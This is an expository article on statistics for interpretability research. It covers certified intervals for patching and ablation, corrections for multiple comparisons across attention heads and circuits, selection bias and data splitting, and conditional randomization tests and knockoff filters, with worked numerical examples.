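With two equally spaced checks at the 0.05 level, the false rejection rate for a normally distributed average is about 8%. It rises to 14% with five checks and 19% with ten. A tester who keeps checking indefinitely will eventually reject any true null hypothesis.

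To avoid this, the tester can fix the number of runs in advance and look at the results only once, or use a method that remains valid at every sample size. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides such a method for ablation and patching experiments.

### Intervals that allow for repeated checks

Amir Asiaee's method starts with a score Y between 0 and 1. The tester states which distribution the inputs X come from and which distribution the interventions I come from. The target is the expected score over both:

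θ = E[Y(X, I)]

In a patching experiment, the score is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores. The tester runs a corrupted prompt, copies in some activations from the original prompt, and computes

(patched logit difference − corrupted) / (original − corrupted),

setting negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

Stating the interventions matters because they can greatly change the result. Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping the 256 of its 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. The tests swapped some of these units' activations between images and checked whether the compressed network still agreed with the original. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

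If the tester fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of

average score ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

which contains θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 runs. A half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445.

A tester who checks the results repeatedly needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain θ simultaneously with probability at least 95%. The current interval is then valid whenever the tester stops. The simplest construction allows the interval at step n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities add up to δ over all n. The resulting intervals are much wider than an interval for a single n fixed in advance. At 738 runs the half-width is 0.109, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 4,170 runs.

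Hoeffding intervals are wide partly because they ignore how much the scores actually vary. The betting version takes this into account. To test a possible value m for the mean, the tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets against m. Each run multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(Y − m),

where the tester chooses λ from earlier results, before seeing the new score. If the mean really is m, the bets are fair, so the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore rule out every m for which it does.

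Suppose every score is 0.97 and the tester bets against a mean of 0.90 with λ = 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows. The capital grows by a factor of 1.035 with each run and passes 20 after 88 runs. The Hoeffding sequence would take nearly 2,000 runs to rule out 0.90.

Asiaee checked the intervals' coverage in 500 repeated experiments for each setting. The main text reports coverage of 0.930 to 1.000 for the betting version. According to Appendix G, the 0.930 is for a 90% interval; it would be too low for a 95% interval. In the hardest test, the tester checked the interval after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 90%, 95% and 99% intervals then had coverage of 0.930, 0.966 and 0.992, all above their nominal levels. These experiments used the digit network, and Asiaee did not repeat them on a language model.

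### Concentrating on likely failures

A tester who finds failures may want to try more interventions like the ones that failed, but a plain average would then exaggerate how common failures are. Asiaee corrects this with importance weights. If the stated distribution picks an intervention 1% of the time and the tester picks it 10% of the time, that intervention's score gets a weight of 0.1. The weighted average still estimates the original θ. To keep the weights from getting too large, the tester keeps drawing a fixed share of interventions from the stated distribution. If that share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

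The correction keeps the estimate unbiased, but adaptive sampling did not save runs in Asiaee's comparison, which used five random seeds. To show that a poor compression scored below 0.70, ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 runs, and the better adaptive method took 118. To show that a good compression scored at least 0.90, random sampling took 1,217 runs, and the two adaptive methods took 1,708 and 3,800. Based on this comparison, Asiaee recommends adaptive sampling for finding failures, and it may still be useful for collecting examples to study.

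### Three heads pass as easily as thirteen

Asiaee also applied the method to IOI circuits of different sizes in GPT-2 small, with a limit of 2,000 runs:

| Heads | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | not certified | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | not certified | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 1,973 | 413 |
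| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 1,954 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 1,875 | 357 |

The 3-head circuit fails with the Hoeffding sequence only because its intervals are wide. After 2,000 runs the half-width is 0.070, so the lower limit is 0.894. If the tester had committed to 2,000 runs in advance, the ordinary Hoeffding interval would have had a half-width of 0.030, and the circuit would have passed easily.

With betting, the circuits of 3 and 13 heads both pass the 0.90 mark after about the same number of runs, so passing gives no reason to think that the other ten heads belong to the mechanism. The three heads are name movers, and their activations on the original prompt already contain the results of the earlier heads' computation. Patching them in therefore restores the behaviour without testing how the network computed the answer. The certificate supports the claim that restoring these heads recovers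 at least 90% of the behaviour on average, but not that they are the whole circuit.

Limiting the score to 1 also hides overshooting, since a circuit that recovered 150% on every prompt would get a perfect score.

To find out whether the larger circuit is better, the tester should run both on the same prompts and compute an interval for the difference in their scores. Asiaee did this for two compressed versions of the digit network, whose scores differed by 0.033. The betting interval had a half-width of 0.016 and excluded zero, while the Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 0.067, included it.

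### How many runs a claim needs

The number of runs needed depends mainly on how close the true score is to the threshold. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive a lower limit for any valid method. Suppose a tester claims that a set of heads passes on the right answer on more than 90% of prompts, and allows a 5% chance of a false claim. A method that is sure to confirm the claim when it is true needs at least ln(20)/D runs on average, where D is the KL divergence between the true success rate and 90%. This is about 180 runs if the true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Close to the threshold, halving the gap roughly quadruples the minimum number of runs.

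The usual practice is to estimate the success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether it exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues tested this on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The estimate supported the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. At 100 prompts, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which is too large to detect a gap of half a point. Their sequential method made no such error in 3,600 trials on language models.

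They then tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test, they registered the claim that some set of at most k heads was sufficient, and they used a pilot study to register a prediction of how many runs the test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 runs each. The number of runs fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of these claims, so a tester can plan the number of runs in advance.

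Claiming that three heads are the smallest sufficient circuit requires much more evidence than claiming only that they are sufficient, because every smaller set must also be ruled out. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 runs, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

### Guarantees for every input in a region

A circuit can have an average recovery of 0.97 and still fail completely on a few prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead looks for circuits whose output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's on every input in a region, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel.

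The method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in the region. The search starts with the full network and removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still meets the tolerance. A second version fixes the input and covers every set of replacement activations that inputs from a region can produce.

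The researchers compared this with a search that checks the tolerance only on sampled inputs. They used the verifier to find out how many of the sampled search's circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region:

| Image task | Sampled search: circuits that hold throughout | Verified search: time per circuit, all nearby inputs | Verified search: time per circuit, all replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
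| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second on each task. A circuit counts as a failure if there is even one bad input anywhere in the region. Such inputs may be extremely rare, so the search's low percentages don't mean that its circuits usually fail.

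The verified guarantee has no sampling error, but it covers only the chosen regions. For the digits, these contain images that differ from the originals by at most 0.01 per pixel. Raising the limit to 0.05 increased the average circuit from 16 to 29 neurons, which is almost the whole network (24 hidden neurons and 10 outputs).

The networks also have to be small. The aircraft model has eight convolutional filters, and even on these tasks the verifier sometimes reached its 45-second limit on a query without an answer. For a language model, average-case intervals are currently the practical option.

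In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a different guarantee that does work on GPT-2 small. It concerns whether a component would stay in the circuit if the dataset changed slightly. They rerun the discovery method 1,000 times, each time deleting examples at random, and keep a component only if nearly all the reruns select it. With their default settings for images, the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one example, at 99.9% confidence.

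Because the method reuses most of the computation, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single discovery run. On IOI, the certified circuit matched the accuracy of the ordinary one with 58% fewer edges. But the guarantee covers only the stability of the selection, so if a discovery method selects the same irrelevant edge every time, that edge will be certified too.

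## Correcting for many components and for selection

A valid p-value limits the risk of a false positive in a single test. If no attention head in GPT-2 small matters, testing all 144 at a level of 0.05 will produce about seven false positives on average (0.05 × 144 = 7.2), whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9%.

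*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and computed the principal components (the main directions of variation) of its activations. Several components correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05. Correcting for the number of components would remove most correlations that arose by chance, but not any that reflect the words in the input.

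### What counts as a comparison

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the level by the number of tests. For GPT-2 small this gives:

| What the tester examines | Tests | Expected false positives at 0.05 | Bonferroni threshold | Random draws needed per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 0.6 | 0.0042 | 239 |
| Heads | 144 | 7.2 | 0.000347 | 2,879 |
| Pairs of heads | 10,296 | 515 | 0.0000049 | 205,919 |
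| Edges | 32,491 | 1,625 | 0.0000015 | 649,819 |

The last column is the smallest number of draws with which a p-value computed as (b + 1)/(m + 1) can reach the threshold.

Choices of method add further comparisons. Mahale listed the options that published implementations offer for circuit discovery on the IOI task, and found seven discovery objectives and seven ablation methods. Five of the ablation methods can each use four kinds of altered prompt, so there are 22 ways to ablate. With two sets of prompt templates and five random seeds, there are 7 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,540 discovery runs. Four metrics and three size thresholds bring the total to 18,480 specifications. A researcher who tries 20 of them and reports the best has made 20 comparisons, even if they describe only one in the paper.

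The tester also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests by the claim they support. For its main claims, it tests whether a score for hidden reasoning differs from zero in each of 16 combinations of software backend, model and dataset. Seven of these tests are significant before correction and six after. This grouping is reasonable if the researchers choose it before they see the results. Otherwise they could make each group just small enough for the interesting results to stay significant after correction.

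### Three corrections on one list of p-values

With m tests, the Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with α/m. This controls the family-wise error rate however the tests depend on each other, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Holm's procedure also controls the family-wise error rate but rejects at least as many hypotheses as the Bonferroni correction. As *Bonferroni-Holm and permutation tests to compare health data* describes, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

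Although the limits rise, the probability of rejecting any true null hypothesis stays at or below α. Suppose the tester first rejects a true null hypothesis at step i. The i − 1 earlier rejections were correct, so at most m − i + 1 null hypotheses are true. The limit at this step is therefore no higher than α divided by the number of true null hypotheses, and the probability that any of them has a p-value that low is at most α.

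The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. The tester finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. With ten invented p-values and α = 0.05, the limits are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
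| 3 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Seven of the p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni rejects two hypotheses, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg six. The fifth p-value is above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit, but the procedure still rejects that hypothesis because the sixth p-value is within its limit.

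If these were the ten smallest p-values from a scan of all 144 heads, none of the three procedures would reject anything, because even 0.0004 is above 0.000347. A paper that reports ten heads therefore needs to say how many the researchers tested.

### When the tests depend on each other

According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate if the p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this positive dependence means that a larger p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes the other p-values tend to be smaller. Benjamini-Hochberg does not control the false discovery rate under every kind of dependence.

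A tester can't assume this for attention heads, because all the heads are measured on the same prompts, and a prompt that makes one head look important may make its backup look unimportant. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows any dependence, but it divides each Benjamini-Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For the ten p-values, the divisor is 2.9, and the procedure rejects only two hypotheses. The divisor is 5.6 for 144 heads and 11 for 32,491 edges.

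*Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) accepts this tradeoff in a study of biological neurons. Among 80 neurons there are 6,320 possible directed connections, so about 316 would pass at the 0.05 level by chance if none were real. The paper uses the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure with a false discovery rate of 10%, on the grounds that the analysis is exploratory and false positives can be checked against an independent map of the connections. Circuit researchers rarely have such a map, except for compiled networks.

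Westfall and Young's method takes the dependence from the data. It compares every head with the largest effect that chance produces among all the heads:

1. On each prompt, record how much ablating each of the 144 heads lowers the logit difference.
2. Divide each head's average drop by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
3. For each prompt, toss a coin, and on tails reverse the signs of all 144 drops. Recompute the t-statistics and keep only the largest.
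4. Repeat step 3 999 times. A head's corrected p-value is (b + 1)/1,000, where b is the number of these maxima that are at least as large as the head's own t-statistic.

Reversing the signs of all the drops on a prompt together preserves the correlations between heads. The method assumes that the prompts are independent and that, for the heads with no effect, reversing the signs of all their drops together leaves the joint distribution of those drops unchanged. Including heads that have an effect can only raise the maxima, so it cannot cause extra false positives. The family-wise guarantee therefore holds for any mixture of true and false null hypotheses, a property that *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* calls strong control.

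The correction is less strict when the correlations are stronger. If the t-statistics were roughly normal and every pair had a correlation of 0.9, a head would need an uncorrected p-value of about 0.008, as if the tester had run six tests instead of 144. The method also needs far fewer draws. In principle, 19 are enough to reach 0.05 because taking the maximum already corrects for the number of heads, although a few hundred or more give a steadier result.

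### Many tests that run until the evidence is clear

The blog post *statistical takes for mech interp research and beyond* advises researchers with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 to collect more data and aim for 0.001, since data in this field are usually easy to collect. Following this advice with ordinary p-values leads to repeated checking, which inflates the false rejection rate.

E-values solve this problem for many tests at once. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against the null. The capital in the betting method of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* is an example. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts Benjamini-Hochberg to e-values in a procedure called e-BH. The tester finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(kα), and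 rejects the k hypotheses with the largest e-values.

e-BH controls the false discovery rate at level α under any dependence among the e-values. If it rejects k hypotheses, each true null hypothesis among them adds 1/k to the share of rejections that are false. The e-value E of each rejected hypothesis is at least m/(kα), so 1/k is at most αE/m. Under a true null hypothesis, the expected value of E is at most 1, so each true null hypothesis adds at most α/m on average, and all of them together add at most α.

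In the earlier betting example, the capital reached 20, the threshold for one test, after 88 runs. A Bonferroni correction for 144 heads raises the threshold to 2,880, which takes 232 runs to reach. If ten heads pass together under e-BH, the threshold for each is only 288, which takes 165 runs. The tester can stop at any time, for any reason based on the data so far.

*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that e-BH often keeps the false discovery rate well below the target, which reduces its power. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses Bonferroni and lists e-BH as the next step for scans of many components. The knockoff filter, covered in a later section, controls the false discovery rate without computing p-values.

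### The best of 100 equally good circuits

All these corrections require a list of the tests. A circuit search instead produces one winner, whose score is partly luck.

Suppose that 100 candidate circuits each recover 85% of the logit difference on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between prompts. The tester scores all of them on 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score will average about 90%, which is 2.5 standard errors too high, and the top-scoring circuit would average only 85% on new prompts. The usual 95% interval around 90% runs from 86% to 94% and excludes the true value. The top-scoring circuit's interval lies entirely above the true value 92% of the time.

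With 1,000 candidates, the bias rises to about 6.5 points. Scores on shared prompts usually have correlated errors, which reduces the bias. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* recommends dividing the error probability by the number of candidates. In the example with 100 circuits, this gives a 99.95% interval of 83% to 97%, which includes the true value. The correction widens the interval but does not change the bias in the 90% estimate.

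*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this kind of error circular analysis, or double dipping, because the researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it. Naming the components in advance avoids it. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), the researchers named two attention heads of a video-language model before the evaluation, and these had the two largest effects among the 32 heads in their layer. There are 496 possible pairs, so the p-value is 1/496, or 0.002. If they had picked the top two after seeing the effects, this result would have been certain.

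Selection can also occur inside a test statistic. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how far attention heads shift towards a passage in the prompt, and compared layer 39 of a model with three other layers. The largest shift in layer 39 was 4.5 times the median shift in the others. But when the researchers shuffled the head labels among all four layers, this ratio was still 3.46 for a randomly chosen layer, because a maximum is nearly always larger than a median. The ratio of medians was 1.90, and the ratio of maximums was 1.16.

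The paper reports the ratio of 1.90 without a p-value because a claim about a layer needs a sample of layers, and it had only four. Correcting for the number of heads would not have helped. At a false discovery rate of 5%, 94 of the 96 heads passed, and testing heads against a null hypothesis of no effect cannot single out a layer when nearly every head has some effect.

### Splitting the data

GPT-2 small has far too many possible circuits for anyone to apply a Bonferroni correction to all of them. The tester can instead use some of the prompts to search for a circuit and the rest to test it. The held-out prompts then provide a single test, however many circuits the tester tried during the search. This works only once, because a tester who revises the circuit after a poor held-out score and scores it again on the same prompts has made those prompts part of the search.

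Splitting the prompts between search and testing reduces power. Suppose that one of the 144 heads matters, and that a single two-sided test at 0.05 on all the prompts would detect it 80% of the time. On half the prompts, the same test would detect it 51% of the time. The tester must also pick the right head using the other half. If the heads' results are independent, that head has the largest measured effect about 20% of the time, so the overall chance of picking and detecting it is about 10%. Testing all 144 heads on all the prompts with a Bonferroni correction would detect it 22% of the time. Correcting is therefore often better than splitting when the tester can list the candidates.

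A held-out set also protects only against the kind of luck that differs between the two sets. The heads in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* kept their effect on held-out prompts, but those prompts had the same format as the ones used for selection. Suppose the 100 equally good circuits differ by luck in which sentence templates suit them, with a standard deviation of 10 points between templates. The tester generates 1,500 prompts from 15 templates, selects the best circuit on half the prompts from each template, and tests it on the other half:

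| Where the tester scores the winner | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The prompts used for selection | 91.7% |
| Held-out prompts from the same templates | 91.2% |
| Prompts from new templates | 85% |

The held-out prompts remove only half a point of the bias, because both halves use the same 15 templates, and a circuit that happens to suit those templates suits both halves. To remove the rest, the tester has to assign each template entirely to one half.

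*statistical takes for mech interp research and beyond* shows how much information can leak between training and test data when both contain tokens from the same answer. It describes a simple classifier trained to tell which answer a token came from, using a small reasoning model's activations at every token of its answers to 50 questions (more than 10,000 tokens). The classifier was right on over 90% of held-out tokens from the same answers, compared with 2% for guessing. A classifier meant to detect whether an answer is correct could therefore do well on such tokens just by recognising the answer. The post recommends keeping all the data from one answer on the same side of the train-test split.

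### Including the analyst's choices in the test

When the choices are few, the tester can build them into the null distribution by repeating the same selection on every shuffled dataset. Bektursun (2026) did this in *Borrowed Geometry* for six layers of the language model Gemma 4 31B, which contain 192 heads. Bektursun connected these layers to a small trainable interface and used them for four tasks on patterns of symbols, such as copying bit strings and adding binary numbers, then ablated each head in turn and selected those with the largest or second-largest effect on a task.

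Four of the heads it picked were also among the top 38 on a text-copying score, which measures how strongly a head attends to matching words in English sentences. If the two measures were unrelated, the probability that four heads all land in the top 38 would be

(38 × 37 × 36 × 35) / (192 × 191 × 190 × 189) = 0.0013.

Bektursun set the cut-off of 38 in advance, but acknowledges that an analyst could have used another cut-off or one of two other attention scores. The study therefore shuffled the scores among the 192 heads 10,000 times, and let the analysis choose the most favourable option each time:

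| What the analysis may choose | p-value |
|---|---|
| Nothing (text-copying score, top 38) | 0.0013 |
| The best of three scores | 0.0013 |
| The best of three cut-offs (30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| The best combination of score and cut-off | 0.0133 |

The last figure, 0.0133, is about as expected. Allowing three cut-offs is equivalent to using the loosest one, for which the formula gives 0.0042, and allowing three scores can at most triple this to 0.0126. The difference is within the error of 10,000 shuffles. By the same reasoning, the second row should be closer to 0.004, and the paper does not explain why it stays at 0.0013.

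The shuffles keep the four heads fixed, so they don't account for the choice of heads. A fifth head also had the second-largest effect on one of the tasks, but it ranked 114th for text copying. With this head included, four of the five are in the top 38, and Bektursun gives the probability of this as 0.006. When the choice of score and cut-off is also taken into account, the same bound as before becomes about 0.05, so the evidence is borderline.

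Shuffling across all 192 heads also ignores layers. Three of the four heads are in layer 27, so the overlap might reflect that layer instead of the individual heads. The layer-stratified shuffle that Pandey used for sycophancy would test this.

### How often circuit papers correct

No survey appears to have counted how often circuit papers correct for multiple comparisons. The closest is *Position* (2026), which checked whether ten interpretability papers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

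Some papers correct for multiple testing. Shi and colleagues used Bonferroni for the edges in their minimality test, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg when comparing circuits for common and rare tokens. Pandey also applied Benjamini-Hochberg to 18 combinations of model and intervention, of which 14 remained significant. These examples show that the corrections are practical, but not how common they are. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for validating circuits among the tools statisticians could still develop.

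## What conditional randomization tests and knockoffs can show about a network

If one feature of a network tracks whether a film review is positive, other features correlated with it will track this too. Their associations with the outcome are real, so correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove them. Statisticians therefore ask the stricter question of whether a variable carries information about the outcome that the other variables lack.

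Let X₁ to Xₚ be the variables, such as p activations recorded on each prompt, and let Y be the outcome. A variable Xⱼ is null if Y is independent of it given the other variables. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to find the variables that are not null. One is a test that gives each variable a p-value, and the other is a filter that controls the false discovery rate without p-values. Both assume that the tester knows the joint distribution of the variables, but neither assumes anything about how Y depends on them.

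### The conditional randomization test

To test whether Xⱼ is null, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how strongly Xⱼ is related to Y, and compute it.
2. On each prompt, draw a new value of Xⱼ from its distribution given the other variables. Leave the other variables and Y as they are.
3. Compute T again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times. The p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1), where b is the number of repetitions in which T is at least as large as it was originally.

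If Xⱼ is null, it is independent of Y given the other variables. The recorded column is then a draw from the same distribution as the K new columns, so all K + 1 columns are exchangeable and the p-value is valid.

For example, the two activations from the section on replacement activations are each +1 or −1 equally often, and they are equal on 90% of inputs. People have labelled 20 film reviews as positive (+1) or negative (−1), and the first activation matches the label on 16 of them. The statistic is the number of reviews on which the second activation matches the label. If the tester redraws the second activation given the first, the redrawn activation matches the label with probability 0.9 on those 16 reviews and 0.1 on the other four, so the average number of matches is 14.8. With marginal resampling, the average is 10.

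| Matches observed | p-value with marginal draws | p-value with conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

With 15 matches, the second activation is related to the label only through its agreement with the first. With 18 matches, it provides information about the label beyond what the first provides.

An ordinary permutation of the second activation has the same flaw as marginal draws. When the other variables have only a few possible values, the tester can permute within groups of prompts that have the same values. For other cases, *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes drawing permutations with unequal probabilities. Suppose the first activation is +1 on one review and −1 on another, and the second activation agrees with it on both. The probability of this arrangement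 is proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability of the swapped arrangement is proportional to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The test swaps the two values 1.2% of the time, whereas an ordinary permutation would swap them half the time.

Both tests recompute the statistic for every variable and every draw. With a Bonferroni correction, testing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes at least 144 × 2,879 = 414,576 computations, and each may involve fitting a regression. The knockoff filter needs only one fit.

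### How the knockoff filter works

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a variable that serves as its control. The knockoffs must meet two requirements:

- If the tester swaps any set of variables with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all 2p variables stays the same.
- The tester creates the knockoffs without using Y.

A shuffled copy of a variable fails the swap requirement, because shuffling destroys its correlation with the other variables.

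For normally distributed variables with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the tester chooses a number sⱼ for each variable and draws the knockoffs so that the originals and knockoffs together have the covariance matrix

| | Originals | Knockoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Σ | Σ − diag(s) |
| Knockoffs | Σ − diag(s) | Σ |

Each knockoff has the same covariance with every other variable as its original. Its covariance with the original is the original's variance minus sⱼ. A larger sⱼ makes the two easier to tell apart, but 2Σ − diag(s) must have no negative eigenvalues, or the table above would not be a possible covariance matrix.

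Suppose two variables have variance 1 and correlation 0.6. The largest value of s that works for both is 0.8, and the knockoffs are

X̃₁ = −0.25X₁ + 0.75X₂ + e

X̃₂ = 0.75X₁ − 0.25X₂ + e,

where e is normal noise with variance 0.6, the same in both lines. Each knockoff has variance 1. X̃₁ has a correlation of 0.6 with X₂, just as X₁ does, but only 0.2 with X₁.

The tester then fits a single model that predicts Y from all 2p variables. Candès and colleagues often use the lasso, a regression that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The statistic for each variable is

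Wⱼ = |coefficient of Xⱼ| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

Other statistics also work, provided that swapping a variable with its knockoff reverses the sign of that variable's W and doesn't change the other W's.

If Xⱼ is null, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The argument has three steps:

1. By construction, swapping Xⱼ with its knockoff does not change the joint distribution of the 2p variables.
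2. The swap does not change how Y depends on them either. Y depends on neither Xⱼ, given the other variables, nor on the knockoffs, which the tester made without looking at Y.
3. The swapped data therefore have the same distribution as the original data. But the swap reverses the sign of Wⱼ, so Wⱼ and −Wⱼ have the same distribution.

The argument also holds for any set of null variables at once, so their signs behave like independent coin flips, whatever the sizes of the W's. The number of variables with W at or below −t is therefore a slightly high estimate of how many null variables have W at or above t. The knockoff+ filter finds the smallest t, among the sizes of the W's, for which

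(1 + number of W's ≤ −t) / (number of W's ≥ t) ≤ q,

and selects every variable whose W is at least t. Candès and colleagues show that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any sample size.

Suppose 12 variables have W's of 4.0, 3.5, 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, −1.5, 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.4. Some of the possible thresholds are:

| t | W's ≥ t | W's ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5 | 0 | 0.20 |
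| 1.8 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |

At q = 0.2, the smallest threshold that qualifies is 1.8, and the filter selects six variables. At q = 0.1, no threshold qualifies, so the filter selects none.

### At least ten variables or none

The numerator of the ratio is at least 1, so the filter has to select at least 1/q variables if it selects any. At the common target of q = 0.1, the minimum is 10, and a single W at or below −t raises it to 20. At this target, the filter could in principle return all 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but not the three name movers alone, however strong the evidence for them.

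The filter also does badly when the number of heads that matter is just below the minimum it can select. Suppose that eight of 144 heads matter, and that their W's are the eight largest in size and all positive. To select anything at q = 0.1, the filter needs two more positive W's, which can come only from null heads. The next two W's are both positive a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the filter almost always selects nothing. Whenever it selects ten or more heads, at least two are false. The false discovery rate is only about 7%, because an empty list counts as having no false discoveries.

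Candès and colleagues also describe a version without the added 1, which can select fewer than ten variables. Its guarantee is weaker because it adds 1/q to the number of selections before computing the share that are false. At q = 0.1 this adds 10, so a list of three heads that are all false counts as only 3/13, or 23%, false. For a circuit of a few heads, the tester should compute p-values and use Holm's procedure or Benjamini-Hochberg, which can reject a single hypothesis.

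### Why the tester must know the distribution

Shah and Peters (2019) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, when the conditioning variables are continuous, no useful test of conditional independence works without information about how the variables depend on each other. If a test's false rejection rate is at most 5% for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, then its power is at most 5% against every conditionally dependent one, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

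A continuous variable can contain information that no realistic sample would reveal. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unrelated quantities, A and B, that each have the thirtieth decimal digit of a third quantity, C, added to them. A and B are then independent given C, but a tester who does not look at that digit will find a strong link between them that C does not seem to explain. The paper also finds that a popular family of tests rejects too often in practice because of errors in estimating how A and B depend on C.

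The theorem of Shah and Peters applies to tests that control the false rejection rate for all null distributions at once. Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. For each null distribution, the rate falls to the chosen level as the sample grows, but the sample size needed can differ between distributions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proves that even these tests cannot reliably detect every dependence. For any such test at the 5% level, and any small margin, there is a dependent distribution for which the rejection rate is at most 5% plus that margin, even with unlimited data. This result is weaker than Shah and Peters's, and Sutherland also constructs a test of this kind that has power above 5% against every alternative.

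There are exceptions when the conditioning variables take only a few values, or when the tester knows the distribution of Xⱼ given the others. Activations are technically discrete because computers store them with limited precision, but a combination of several hundred of them will hardly ever occur twice. In practice, the tester has to learn the conditional distribution. This is easier for networks than in most sciences, because the tester can record activations on as much unlabelled text as the budget allows.

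The estimate has to be very good, however. Berrett and colleagues prove that the false rejection rate of both the conditional randomization test and their permutation test is at most α plus the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It refers to all n values of Xⱼ together, so small errors add up. Suppose that Xⱼ is normal given the other variables, and that the tester's estimate of its mean is slightly too high on each of 1,000 prompts:

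| Error in the mean, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Limit on the false rejection rate at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

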